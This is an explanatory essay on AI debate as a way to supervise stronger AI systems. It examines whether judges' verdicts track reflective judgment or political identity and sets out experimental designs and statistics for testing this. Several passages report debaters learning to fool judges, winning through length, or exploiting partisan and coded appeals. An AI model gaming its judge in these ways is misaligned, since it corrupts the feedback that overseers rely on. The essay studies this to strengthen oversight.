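# Testing whether AI debate verdicts track reflection or political identity

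## How AI debate works and why a judge's politics might matter

In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, either a person or another AI model, decides who wins. AI safety researchers study it as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Someone who could not answer a question alone may still recognize which of two arguments holds up after each side has had a chance to attack the other's. The verdict can then serve as feedback for training.

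Anyone who knows the answer to an arithmetic question can check a judge's verdict on it, but political and moral questions often have no answer key. Suppose a judge who supports a left-wing party reads a debate on a carbon tax and sides with the tax. That may be her reflective verdict, meaning the one she would give after ample time, information and exposure to opposing arguments. It may also be an identity-driven verdict, meaning it would have been different if her attachment to her political group had been different, with the evidence and her prior beliefs and values unchanged. Knowing which side she chose is not enough to tell whether her verdict is reflective or identity-driven.

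### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries only to maximise its chance of winning. The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing. In the original proposal the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, but most later experiments assign the sides, which forces one debater to defend something false.

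Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob leads until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The debate follows a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, leaving out others such as those about beaches or air fares. Irving and colleagues reason that if both players are strong, the result of one line is good evidence about the whole tree.

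Debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a system that trains by debating copies of itself should become more honest. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test. In their experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed by revealing pixels to a weak classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 88.9% when it saw six pixels chosen in debate, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random ones. Because identifying digits is not a political question, the experiment did not test whether a judge's politics affect the verdict.

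*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how a verdict becomes a training signal. A Gemini model writes a solution to a maths problem, the same model acts as a critic and attacks the solution, and a weaker model judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, and training adjusts the model to increase its rewards. The solver soon learned to fool the judge when there was no critic, but adding one kept the judge's votes in line with the true answers for much longer. In early runs with no word limit, however, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. A debater trained this way learns whatever wins, including appeals to party loyalty if party loyalty sways the judge.

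Researchers also use "debate" to mean several models discussing a question and taking a majority vote, with no separate judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes that use from this one.

### Consultancy and questions with known answers

To test whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) established this baseline, using people as well as GPT-4 in the AI's role. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The consultant defended the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after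 a consultancy. With GPT-4 arguing, judges' accuracy did not differ between the two conditions.

Newer models have done better. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological topics. Human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy left its judges correct about half the time.

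Debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth, because where one exists, developers can train on it directly. But without one, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right answer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe this problem and propose starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not.

Fiction suits that plan well. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, describe such neutral starting points as the ideal and warn that real evaluators will often lack them. Policy questions have no answer key, and judges arrive with opinions about them. Some experiments have come closer to these conditions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate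 Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, gave COVID-19 claims to judges with opposed prior beliefs, but those claims had verified answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions.

Some influences on debate verdicts can be measured even when the correct answer is unknown. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated AI debates about detective stories and rewrote one side in a manipulative style, such as heavy jargon, fallacious reasoning or excessive length. Sometimes the rewritten side accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across 369 human judges, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side. The experimenters had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so such styles would probably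 have a smaller effect in general. Researchers can use the same approach for political questions by changing something that ought not to matter and checking whether the verdicts move.

### The aim of recovering reflective judgment

A verdict on a carbon tax has no answer key to match, so it needs another standard. Irving and Askell start from whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". The target is the answer a person would give if they had all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to help the person avoid their biases by pointing them out. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell list in-group bias, the habit of favouring one's own group, among the biases to correct.

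They doubt that the idea is well defined for actual people, whose moral judgments mix reasoning with intuition and emotion. They also expect individuals and cultures to keep disagreeing even at reflective equilibrium, so a split between left-leaning and right-leaning judges is not, on its own, a sign that anything went wrong.

Debate could move a judge closer to this target or further from it. Irving and Askell describe it as an amplifier. If a biased judge adjusts once a debater exposes the bias, the judge's verdicts improve. But a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. In their example, a system learns to put policy arguments in coded racial language because it is persuasive.

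The 2018 proposal had already raised this worry as belief bias, the tendency to rate arguments by whether one already believes the conclusion. Its suggested remedies include a majority vote of several judges and giving more weight to the better ones. A majority vote helps when judges make different mistakes, but judges from the same party may well make the same one. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a debate protocol that tolerates human error on a small fraction of questions. A commenter asked how anyone could verify that fraction when there are no known answers to compare against. One reply suggested using larger teams, more expertise and more time on some questions, then checking how far the answers produced with less effort fall short.

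### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want to be accurate use the mental strategies that seem most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the ones most likely to yield it. People in the second group still need a justification that seems reasonable, which limits what they can believe. This limit may be weaker in an AI debate than in ordinary life. A judge who wants to reject the carbon tax does not have to invent a reasonable-sounding case against it, because one of the debaters has just supplied one.

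### Identity-protective cognition

The law professor Dan Kahan applies the idea to groups. In identity-protective cognition, people credit or dismiss evidence in patterns that match the beliefs most common in their group. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, 2017) argues that on such issues the people best at avoiding scientific misconceptions are also the most polarised. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) reports an experiment in which subjects who scored highest on cognitive reflection, a measure of the disposition to check one's first intuition, were the most likely to show ideologically motivated thinking. Kahan's explanation is that certain beliefs signal loyalty to a group that matters to the person, and good reasoners are better at protecting those beliefs. If that is right, giving more weight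 to cleverer judges could backfire on political questions. This evidence comes from political psychology, not AI debates, and other researchers dispute whether such patterns are evidence of a motive at all.

### A carbon-tax debate with two judges

For example, two AI debaters might argue over whether the country should introduce a carbon tax, with Debater A for the tax and Debater B against it. A says that a tax makes polluters pay for the damage they cause and lets firms find the cheapest ways to cut emissions. B answers that poorer households spend more of their income on fuel. A proposes returning the revenue to everyone in equal payments. B replies that a later government could keep the money. Two judges then read the debate. Laura, who leans left and whose party supports the tax, gives the win to A. Robert, who leans right and whose party opposes it, gives the win to B. Each judge has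 picked the congenial side, which is the side their own political group usually favours.

Their politics could have reached these verdicts by five routes.

Laura and Robert may disagree because they started with different beliefs. Before reading the debate, Laura thought it likely that a tax would cut emissions substantially and Robert thought it unlikely. Their values may also differ. They could agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much a household should pay now to prevent harm in fifty years. They may also know different things. Laura has read about carbon taxes abroad, while Robert runs a haulage firm and knows how a rise in fuel prices affects it.

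Trust in sources is harder to classify. Suppose A cites a panel of economists, and Laura believes them but Robert does not. Robert may have seen similar panels get forecasts wrong, in which case his distrust is another prior belief. Or he may distrust them because they seem to belong to the other political side. Econlib (2016), an economics blog, quotes Kahan's view that group members fit even reports of expert opinion to their group's position.

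The last route is wanting to side with one's group. Robert may sense that B is speaking for people like him, and want B to win.

Under the definition, only this last route and any part of Robert's distrust that follows party lines alone are identity-driven. The test is whether his verdict would flip if his party attachment changed while his evidence, prior beliefs and values stayed the same. His party may well have shaped those beliefs and values years ago, but that earlier influence doesn't count under the definition.

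A verdict can also differ from the one a judge would reach on reflection without political identity being the cause. If Robert misread A's point about equal payments, he made an ordinary mistake that more time would probably fix. Conversely, Laura may vote for A purely out of loyalty and still give the answer she would reach after a year of study.

### Odds, log-odds and odds ratios

Simple arithmetic shows how much two judges can disagree because of their prior beliefs alone. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 (80 divided by 20). Odds are convenient because evidence multiplies them. Suppose Laura starts at 60% on the claim that the tax would cut emissions substantially, Robert starts at 10%, and the debate gives both of them evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it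 is false.

| | Before | Odds before | Odds after | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laura | 60% | 1.5 | 6 | 86% |
| Robert | 10% | 0.11 | 0.44 | 31% |

If each judge votes for the tax only when the claim is more likely true than false, they still give opposite verdicts, though neither has treated the evidence unfairly. Both moved by the same amount in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, although Laura moved further in percentage points (26 against 21). Log-odds turn multiplication into addition, so multiplying each judge's odds by 4 adds the logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

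An odds ratio compares two groups by dividing the odds in one by the odds in the other. If 80 of 100 left-leaning judges favour Debater A, their odds are 80 to 20, or 4. If 40 of 100 right-leaning judges do, their odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is then 6, while a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Left-leaning judges are twice as likely to favour A (80% against 40%), not six times as likely. The ideology gap is the difference between the two shares, which here is 40 percentage points.

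Liu and colleagues analysed their detective verdicts in log-odds and converted the result to percentage points. If judges would otherwise have split evenly, a shift of 8.6 points means a side won 58.6% of verdicts when it had the manipulative style and 41.4% when its opponent did, an odds ratio of about 2.

### The tests

Laura's and Robert's two verdicts cannot reveal which route either of them took. Before running any test, an experimenter has to decide how to tell an identity effect from a difference in values or prior beliefs. The tests then follow in this order:

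1. Compare the verdicts of left-leaning and right-leaning judges on the same debates.
2. Ask mirrored questions, which keep the principle and swap the group that benefits, and look for double standards.
3. Remove the identity cues, meaning anything that signals which political group a speaker or position belongs to, and have the debate judged again.
4. Change what the debaters believe about the judge's politics and see whether they change their arguments, which is known as tailoring.
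5. Count the appeals to identity in a set of debates and check whether they win.
6. Use the reasons that judges state to infer what drove their verdicts.
7. Ask the same judges again after a delay.
8. Let judges deliberate at length and use their conclusions as the standard for quick verdicts.
9. Check whether persona judges, language models instructed to judge as a person with stated demographics and politics, can stand in for partisan humans.

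## Telling identity effects from different values and prior beliefs

Four things feed into a judge's verdict: the evidence the judge has seen (E), prior beliefs (P), values (V) and attachment to a political group (G). If f stands for the way a judge turns those four into a verdict, the verdict is identity-driven when

f(E, P, V, G) ≠ f(E, P, V, G′)

where G′ is some other attachment and E, P and V stay exactly as they were. The definition is counterfactual, and nobody can observe a Robert who has a different party and is otherwise unchanged. Researchers can only look for people who resemble him in everything except attachment, or change the situation so that his attachment matters more or less. They also have to say which G′ they mean, because a verdict that survives taking Robert's party away might still flip if he joined the opposing one.

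Left-leaning and right-leaning judges usually differ in E, P and V as well as G, so their verdicts would split even if G had no effect. Almost all research on separating these causes comes from political psychology and economics, and involves human subjects but no AI debaters.

### Opposite verdicts with no bias

Suppose Laura and Robert judge a second debate, on whether police should use facial-recognition cameras. One factual question is whether the cameras would cut violent crime. Robert starts with a probability of 0.8 that they would, and Laura starts with 0.2. Both treat the debate as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning they think they would be three times as likely to hear such arguments if the cameras work as if they don't. Robert's odds rise from 4 to 12, so his probability becomes 0.92. Laura's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, so hers becomes 0.43. If each votes for the cameras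 only when they think the cameras probably work, Robert votes for and Laura votes against. As with the carbon tax, neither was biased, and this time their probabilities ended up closer together than they began.

The gap between two parties can also widen without party bias in how anyone weighs the evidence. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, imagines three Democrats and three Republicans reading a study on whether humans are the main cause of climate change. All six give the study a likelihood ratio of 3, but two of the Republicans had read it before, so rereading it doesn't change their views. The third Republican goes from thinking there is a 1% chance that humans are the main cause to thinking there is a 3% chance, while one of the Democrats goes from 33% to 60%. The number who think humans are probably the main cause rises from two to three among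 the Democrats and stays at one among the Republicans, so the gap between the parties doubles from 33 to 67 percentage points.

Judges who agree on every fact can still reach different verdicts because their values differ. Suppose the cameras add 10 units of safety if they work and reduce liberty by 6 units whether they work or not. A judge who is certain that they work and counts liberty once gets 10 − 6 = 4 and approves, while an equally certain judge who counts liberty double gets 10 − 12 = −2 and rejects. The table also includes the two probabilities from the debate, multiplying the 10 units of safety by the chance of getting them.

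| Belief that the cameras work | Counts liberty once | Counts liberty double |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | +4.0, approves | −2.0, rejects |
| 92% | +3.2, approves | −2.8, rejects |
| 43% | −1.7, rejects | −7.7, rejects |

A rejection may therefore come from someone who doubts that the cameras work, or from someone who believes they work but places a high value on liberty. People choose their parties partly for their values, so the weights they give those values will tend to differ by party and produce an ideology gap.

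### When attachment changes the weight of the evidence

A third judge, Nadia, belongs to a party that opposes the cameras. She starts at 40% and, like Laura and Robert, will vote for the cameras if she thinks they probably work. If she updated by a likelihood ratio of 3, she would reach 67% and vote in favour. But she wants her party to be right, so she looks for flaws in the arguments for the cameras, accepts the arguments against them without scrutiny, and treats the whole debate as having a likelihood ratio of 1. She stays at 40% and votes against. Her verdict is identity-driven because she would have voted for the cameras without her attachment to her party.

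If Laura discounted the debate in the same way, she would stay at 20% instead of rising to 43%, but she would vote against the cameras in either case. Her attachment would have distorted how she weighed the evidence without making her verdict identity-driven. An experimenter who recorded only votes would miss this distortion. Recording probabilities before and after the debate would at least show that hers had not changed.

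Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, writes the distortion as an extra term in Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φM

M measures how much more attractive one conclusion is to the person than the other, and φ measures how much weight the person gives that attraction. A Bayesian has φ = 0. In Nadia's case, φM is about −1.1, which cancels the natural logarithm of 3.

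Identity effects are hard to tell from differences in trust. Suppose the argument for the cameras rests on an engineering panel's conclusion that they work. A judge who thinks such panels are right 75% of the time should give that conclusion a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3. A judge who thinks they are right half the time should give it a ratio of 1. If Nadia holds the second view, she will stay at 40% and vote against the cameras without any partisan motive, and her answers will be the same as those of the Nadia who wanted her party to win.

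Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call the difficulty of telling identity effects from different prior beliefs the observational equivalence problem. In their example, a climate sceptic dismisses a scientific report and believes an article about a climate hoax. The sceptic may be protecting an opinion, or may sincerely distrust scientists and trust the news outlet. Even moving away from a message can be sensible, since a listener who thinks that a speaker is well informed and has opposed interests may reasonably do the opposite of what the speaker recommends. Druckman and McGrath conclude that most of the climate evidence fits both accounts and that researchers have seldom shown motivated reasoning, but they do not infer that it is rare.

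What people want to believe may also affect whom they trust. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) proposes a model in which someone who wants to think well of a politician may also adjust related beliefs, such as how biased the newspapers covering that politician are. Nadia's low opinion of engineers could have begun that way. Asking her how much she trusts them would record her opinion but not show where it came from.

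AI judges raise the same difficulty. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes two analysts reading the same reports of election irregularities, one updating a strong prior belief and the other looking for evidence to support a favoured outcome. Because both may reach the same conclusion, the paper proposes examining the intermediate steps of the analysis. This is easier with an AI agent than with a person reading a debate, because an experimenter can log the agent's searches and calculations.

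### Kahan's experimental paradigm

Kahan proposes holding the evidence fixed and changing what believing it would mean for the subject's group. The experimenter randomly assigns people to versions of the same material that differ only in which side they seem to favour. If people with opposing outlooks change how much weight they give the material as its political meaning changes, Kahan takes this as a sign of politically motivated reasoning. He distinguishes it from confirmation bias, in which people weigh evidence by what they already believe. In his account, group loyalty produces both the prior belief and the weighing, so the belief appears to cause the weighing.

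In one experiment that Kahan recounts, subjects saw the credentials of a highly qualified scientist and judged whether he was an expert on a disputed risk such as global warming. Half read that he considered the risk high, and half that he considered it low. Subjects tended to call him an expert when he held the usual position among people who shared their cultural outlook. In another experiment, subjects watched a film of a demonstration. The experimenters told some viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and others that they were gay-rights advocates. Viewers with opposing outlooks disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at pedestrians, and so did viewers who shared an outlook but believed the protest was for different causes.

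The best-known study in this line is *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, 2017). Subjects had to judge from a set of results whether a treatment had helped. The problem was designed to mislead anyone who answered at a glance. In an invented example, 150 of 200 patients who used a skin cream improved, as did 45 of 50 who did not. More users improved, but their rate of improvement was lower (75% against 90%). When the data described a treatment for a rash, subjects who scored high on numeracy, the ability and inclination to use quantitative information, did much better than the rest. When the same data described a gun control measure, answers split along political lines and became less accurate. The split was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues infer that these subjects used their skill selectively, to reach the answer that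 suited their side.

Prior beliefs could also explain this difference. A numerate person with a firm view on gun control may check a surprising result harder for the same reason that a chemist rechecks a surprising measurement. Most people have no firm view about a new skin cream, so they have no such reason to look harder at the result in the rash version.

Researchers have since tested the numeracy effect on other topics, including climate change risk (Nurse and Grant, 2019, *I'll See It When I Believe It*). The wider claim that better reasoners are more biased has met contrary evidence. *Bayesian or biased?*, by Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, compared people's beliefs after reading political information with what an unbiased Bayesian would have believed. It found little sign that analytic thinking magnified political bias, and the more analytic subjects ended up closer to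 the benchmark. The study used a different task from the skin-cream problem and measured cognitive reflection instead of numeracy, but Kahan's 2013 experiment also measured cognitive reflection and suggested the opposite. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2* also cites the greater polarisation of good reasoners, but that is weaker support for the claim, since good reasoners may also have read more, and read different things. An experimenter choosing judges for a debate has no firm ground for preferring less analytic people, or for assuming that analytic people are free of this bias.

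### The objection and Kahan's reply

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object to the two most common designs in this field. One presents the same research methods but varies whether the conclusion is congenial to the participant. The other attributes the same information to either a friendly or an opposing party. Either design isolates motive only if changing the version affects people through motive alone, a condition called excludability. Tappin and colleagues argue that this condition often fails because the change also alters other things that affect reasoning.

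In the study of scientists' credentials, participants who think the evidence for global warming is overwhelming have some reason, whatever their own politics, to doubt the competence of a scientist who denies it. Similarly, a viewer of the protest film may believe from experience that one kind of protester is more aggressive, and may interpret an ambiguous shove accordingly.

Kahan's 2016 essay predates this critique but addresses parts of it. He sorts subjects by group outlook instead of prior opinion, which he considers a better basis for inferring motive. This only partly helps, because outlook and opinion are correlated. He also cites experiments on topics new to the subjects. For example, people who knew almost nothing about nanotechnology still divided along cultural lines after reading about its risks. But they already had beliefs about technology and regulation in general, which could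 have influenced their responses.

His geoengineering experiment is harder to explain by prior beliefs. People with pro-market views rated evidence for global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological fix that might make limits on emissions unnecessary. People with anti-market views found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about tighter emission limits. Neither text was about whether the planet was warming, so a fixed prior belief on that point would not predict the change. A difference in trust still might, because scientists who discuss technological fixes may look less like campaigners for regulation and so seem more credible to pro-market readers.

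Kahan also replies that a pattern of judgments can be compatible with Bayes' theorem without showing that the person is seeking the truth. The theorem describes how to use a likelihood ratio, not how to get one. People who derive the ratio from their existing opinions break no rule of probability, but they never correct a mistake, however good the evidence. A judge in an AI debate whose opinions decide which arguments count is therefore a poor judge, even if party loyalty plays no part. Developers would want to know about both faults, but the remedies differ. Hiding party labels might reduce the influence of party loyalty, but it would do little to stop judges from dismissing arguments that contradict their opinions.

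Experimenters can also change the motive directly. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Bolsen and colleagues on a US energy law. Without special instructions, people supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. The endorsements had no effect on participants who were told they would have to justify their position on the law. This is evidence that goals contribute to the effect, though Druckman and McGrath note that the instructions may not resemble how people behave outside a survey. Other participants had to justify their party affiliation, which may simply have encouraged them to express support for their party.

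### Removing the role of prior beliefs

Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* gives subjects messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source's reliability. One question asks for the US murder and manslaughter rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Subjects choose a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose a subject says 60 per million. She then reads that the answer is greater than 60, and has to say how likely it is that the message came from True News, which is always right, rather than Fake News, which is always wrong. True News sends that message if the rate is above 60, and Fake News sends it if the rate is below 60. She considers these equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message should not change her view of the source. Bayesian updating therefore cannot explain any systematic tendency to trust messages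 that suit her party.

Thaler ran the test on 987 American workers from Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and paid them for accuracy. They rated messages that favoured their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it. The effect was clear on eight of nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Ratings of messages on neutral topics fell in between, and a replication a year later gave the same main result. This is the cleanest evidence that political motive can distort inference. Kahan would object to the sample, because he argues that Mechanical Turk workers lean left and that the conservatives among them are probably untypical. Thaler's sample had 627 Democratic supporters and 270 Republican supporters.

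If ratings centre on an even chance, a 9-point gap is about 54.5% against 45.5%, which means multiplying or dividing the odds by 1.2. If Nadia discounted the camera debate by that much, she would use a likelihood ratio of 2.5 instead of 3 and end at 62.5% instead of 67%, so she would still vote in favour. Only a judge who was already near the voting threshold would change their vote. But a debate contains many arguments, and ten discounts of that size would together divide the odds by about six if they accumulated, which nobody has measured.

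Thaler's messages are unlike anything in a real debate. Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, has worked on tests that use ordinary political information. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) start from the point that a test probably can't detect a motive that affects only prior beliefs. Someone who gives a claim a 20% chance of being true out of loyalty will respond to new information exactly as someone who reached 20% by reading the research. The counterfactual definition avoids this problem by holding prior beliefs fixed.

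If a motive affects how people handle new information, the order in which they receive it should matter. Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever the order of the evidence. But someone who learns that their party opposes a measure before reading the arguments can ignore the inconvenient ones, whereas someone who learns it afterwards has already taken them in. Little and Nunnari showed 1,500 Americans six real ballot propositions with prominent supporters and opponents in both parties, so that they could truthfully present either party as in favour. An endorsement from a participant's own party raised support by about 12 percentage points compared with one from the other party. Participants also rated reasons that matched their existing view as more persuasive. Earlier researchers often took such patterns as proof of motive, but showing the endorsement first did not increase its effect.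 The estimate was slightly negative, and the data rule out an increase of more than about one point.

In their other experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to write an argument for or against a proposition. Participants who learned their side only after reading the background information still moved 7 points towards it. Those who learned it beforehand moved nearly 5 points further. Having to argue a side seems to have biased participants' reading in a way that knowing the party line did not.

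A judge in an AI debate evaluates arguments but doesn't make them, so the experiment that found no bias is the closer match to the judge's task. However, it used propositions with no settled party label, whereas a carbon tax has one. Thaler used heavily political topics and did find an effect. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds that it does not justify claims of pervasive or inevitable partisan bias. That seems right, but an effect could still be large enough to decide close debates.

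### What to measure before the debate

Because so many causes produce the same verdict, a debate study has to measure them separately, and before the judges read anything.

The experimenter should first measure prior beliefs by asking judges for a probability for each factual claim on which the verdict depends, such as whether a carbon tax would cut emissions substantially. Asking for a general opinion of the tax would mix facts with values. Judges should also say how sure they are of each probability, since a judge who is at 50% after years of reading will move less than one who has never considered the matter. Finally, they should say which of the arguments they have already heard. Otherwise, the experimenter will mistake people who already knew the arguments, like Kahan's two well-read Republicans, for stubborn ones.

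Measuring value weights requires questions in which the facts are not in dispute. The experimenter can stipulate that the cameras bring 10 units of safety, then increase the loss of liberty until the judge changes sides. A judge who weighs liberty and safety equally will switch when the loss reaches 10 units, and one who gives liberty double weight will switch at 5. Real questions would use crime figures and specific intrusions instead of units. People may be more flexible in such exercises than in life. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) gave one group a fact relevant to a political value judgment and another group the same fact as a hypothetical. People answering the hypothetical reported views quite different from those of a control group. According to Little and Nunnari's summary, people who received the fact as real changed their views less, particularly when it was unfavourable to them. The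 difference may reflect motivated reasoning, or it may arise because people can doubt a real fact but have to accept a stipulated one, which is the trust problem again.

Judges should rate their trust in sources, including the AI debaters, before they know which side each source supports. If they rate a source afterwards, its position will already have affected the rating, as in the experiment with the scientists' credentials. Party loyalty is less likely to shape the ratings if judges are asked how often an institute is right on subjects with no party angle.

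The last measurement is strength of identity. Thaler had subjects rate each party from 0 to 100, and Little and Nunnari asked four questions about how much people's party was part of their social identity. Either measure is better here than a left–right scale, which also picks up values. Kahan treats political outlook, cultural worldview and similar measures as imperfect proxies for one underlying disposition. That is reasonable when an experiment randomly changes the political meaning of the evidence. He says in the Cultural Cognition Project post *Proof of ideologically motivated reasoning* that his experiments don't require him to know how strongly each side feels. A study that only shows judges a debate has no such manipulation, so it cannot separate V from G if its measure of identity also includes values.

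Asking judges these questions just before the debate could change their verdicts. Kahan raises this problem with a 1979 experiment on capital punishment, in which subjects stated their views, immediately read contrary evidence, and may have felt bound to deny that it had influenced them. Collecting the answers a week or so earlier would reduce this pressure, and comparing the verdicts with those of a random group of judges who weren't asked would show whether any remained.

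An experimenter can use these measurements, usually in a regression model, to compare judges who share beliefs, values and trust but differ in party attachment. Measurement errors will still make the comparison less accurate. If Laura says 20% when she means 10%, part of her disagreement with Robert will look like party loyalty when it actually comes from a prior belief that the questionnaire recorded wrongly.

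## Comparing the verdicts of judges with different politics

The most direct test is whether debate brings the verdicts of left-leaning and right-leaning judges closer together or pushes them further apart. An experimenter recruits both kinds of judge, shows a debate to a random half of each group, and compares their verdicts with those of the judges who saw no debate. Two experiments on AI debate come close to this design, but both sorted judges by their beliefs about the topic rather than by party.

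### The regression and its interaction term

Suppose the question is the carbon tax. The experimenter fits a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a vote for the tax from the judge's politics, from whether the judge read the debate, and from the product of the two:

log-odds(vote for the tax) = β₀ + β₁·Left + β₂·Debate + β₃·(Left × Debate)

*Left* is 1 for left-leaning judges and 0 for right-leaning ones. *Debate* is 1 for judges who read the debate and 0 for those who did not. Their product is therefore 1 only for left-leaning judges who read the debate.

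Among judges who saw no debate, the log-odds are β₀ on the right and β₀ + β₁ on the left, so the ideology gap is β₁. Among judges who read the debate, the log-odds are β₀ + β₂ on the right and β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ on the left, so the gap is β₁ + β₃. Debate therefore changes the gap by β₃, the interaction coefficient.

Suppose that, without a debate, 70% of left-leaning judges and 30% of right-leaning judges support the tax. The table compares two effects a debate might have on these judges.

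| | Left | Right | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debate | 70% | 30% | 40 | 1.69 | 5.4 |
| Debate narrows the gap | 60% | 40% | 20 | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| Debate widens the gap | 80% | 20% | 60 | 2.77 | 16 |

β₃ is 0.81 − 1.69 = −0.88 if the debate narrows the gap, and 2.77 − 1.69 = +1.08 if it widens the gap. Software often reports β₃ as an odds ratio, here 0.41 or 2.9, which is the factor by which debate multiplies the original odds ratio of 5.4.

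With equal numbers of judges on each side, overall support is 50% in every row. An experimenter who looked only at the average effect would conclude that debate had done nothing, whether it had halved the gap or widened it by half.

A study without a comparison group can measure the gap between judges' verdicts after a debate, but not how much the debate changed that gap. Suppose judges who have read a debate split 60% to 40%. If similar judges who haven't read it split 70% to 30%, the debate halved the gap, from 40 points to 20. If they split 52% to 48%, the debate made the gap five times as large, from 4 points to 20.

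### Percentage points or log-odds

The gap between left and right can shrink in percentage points while growing in log-odds. Suppose debate raises support from 90% to 95% among judges on the left and from 50% to 60% among judges on the right. The gap shrinks from 40 to 35 percentage points, but it grows from 2.20 to 2.54 in log-odds because moving from 90% to 95% roughly doubles the odds, while moving from 50% to 60% multiplies them by 1.5.

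Neither answer is wrong, but an experimenter who chooses the scale after seeing the data can choose it to get a preferred conclusion. Percentage points seem the better primary measure for AI debate, at least when the debater's reward is its share of the judges' votes, because they measure how much that reward depends on who judges. Log-odds are a useful check when one group is already close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move.

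### What a change in the gap can show

Because the experimenter assigns the debate at random, β₃ measures an effect of the debate. But political identity may not explain that effect, since the experimenter cannot assign judges' politics at random. The debate's best evidence may be new to only one group, or its arguments may appeal to values that one group holds more strongly.

The measurements of prior beliefs, values and trust come in here, but adding them to the regression as ordinary controls isn't enough. Suppose judges who are sure of their opinion move less in a debate, and right-leaning judges happen to be surer about the carbon tax. A model that includes sureness but not its product with Debate assumes that sureness matters equally with and without a debate. It will then attribute the extra stubbornness of sure judges to their politics. The remedy is to add both terms for each control:

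… + β₄·Sureness + β₅·(Sureness × Debate)

Prior beliefs, values and trust need the same treatment. Replacing the left–right variable with a measure of party attachment also helps. Whatever then remains of β₃ might reflect identity, along with anything the questionnaires measured badly.

An interaction of zero doesn't show that the judges are unbiased, either. If Robert would vote against the tax out of party loyalty both before and after the debate, he contributes nothing to β₃. The test measures how debate changes the difference between groups, but not how much of that difference came from loyalty in the first place.

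### Why interactions need so many judges

To estimate the average effect of debate, an experimenter compares one half of the judges with the other half. To estimate the interaction, the experimenter compares two differences, and each of the four averages comes from only a quarter of the judges. This doubles the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many judges. If the interaction is only half as large as the average effect, estimating it with the same precision relative to its size takes sixteen times as many.

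The rough figures below show the scale of the problem, assuming each judge gives one verdict, votes split about evenly, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Effect to detect | Judges needed |
|---|---|
| Debate moves average support by 10 points | 780 |
| Debate changes the ideology gap by 10 points | 3,100 |
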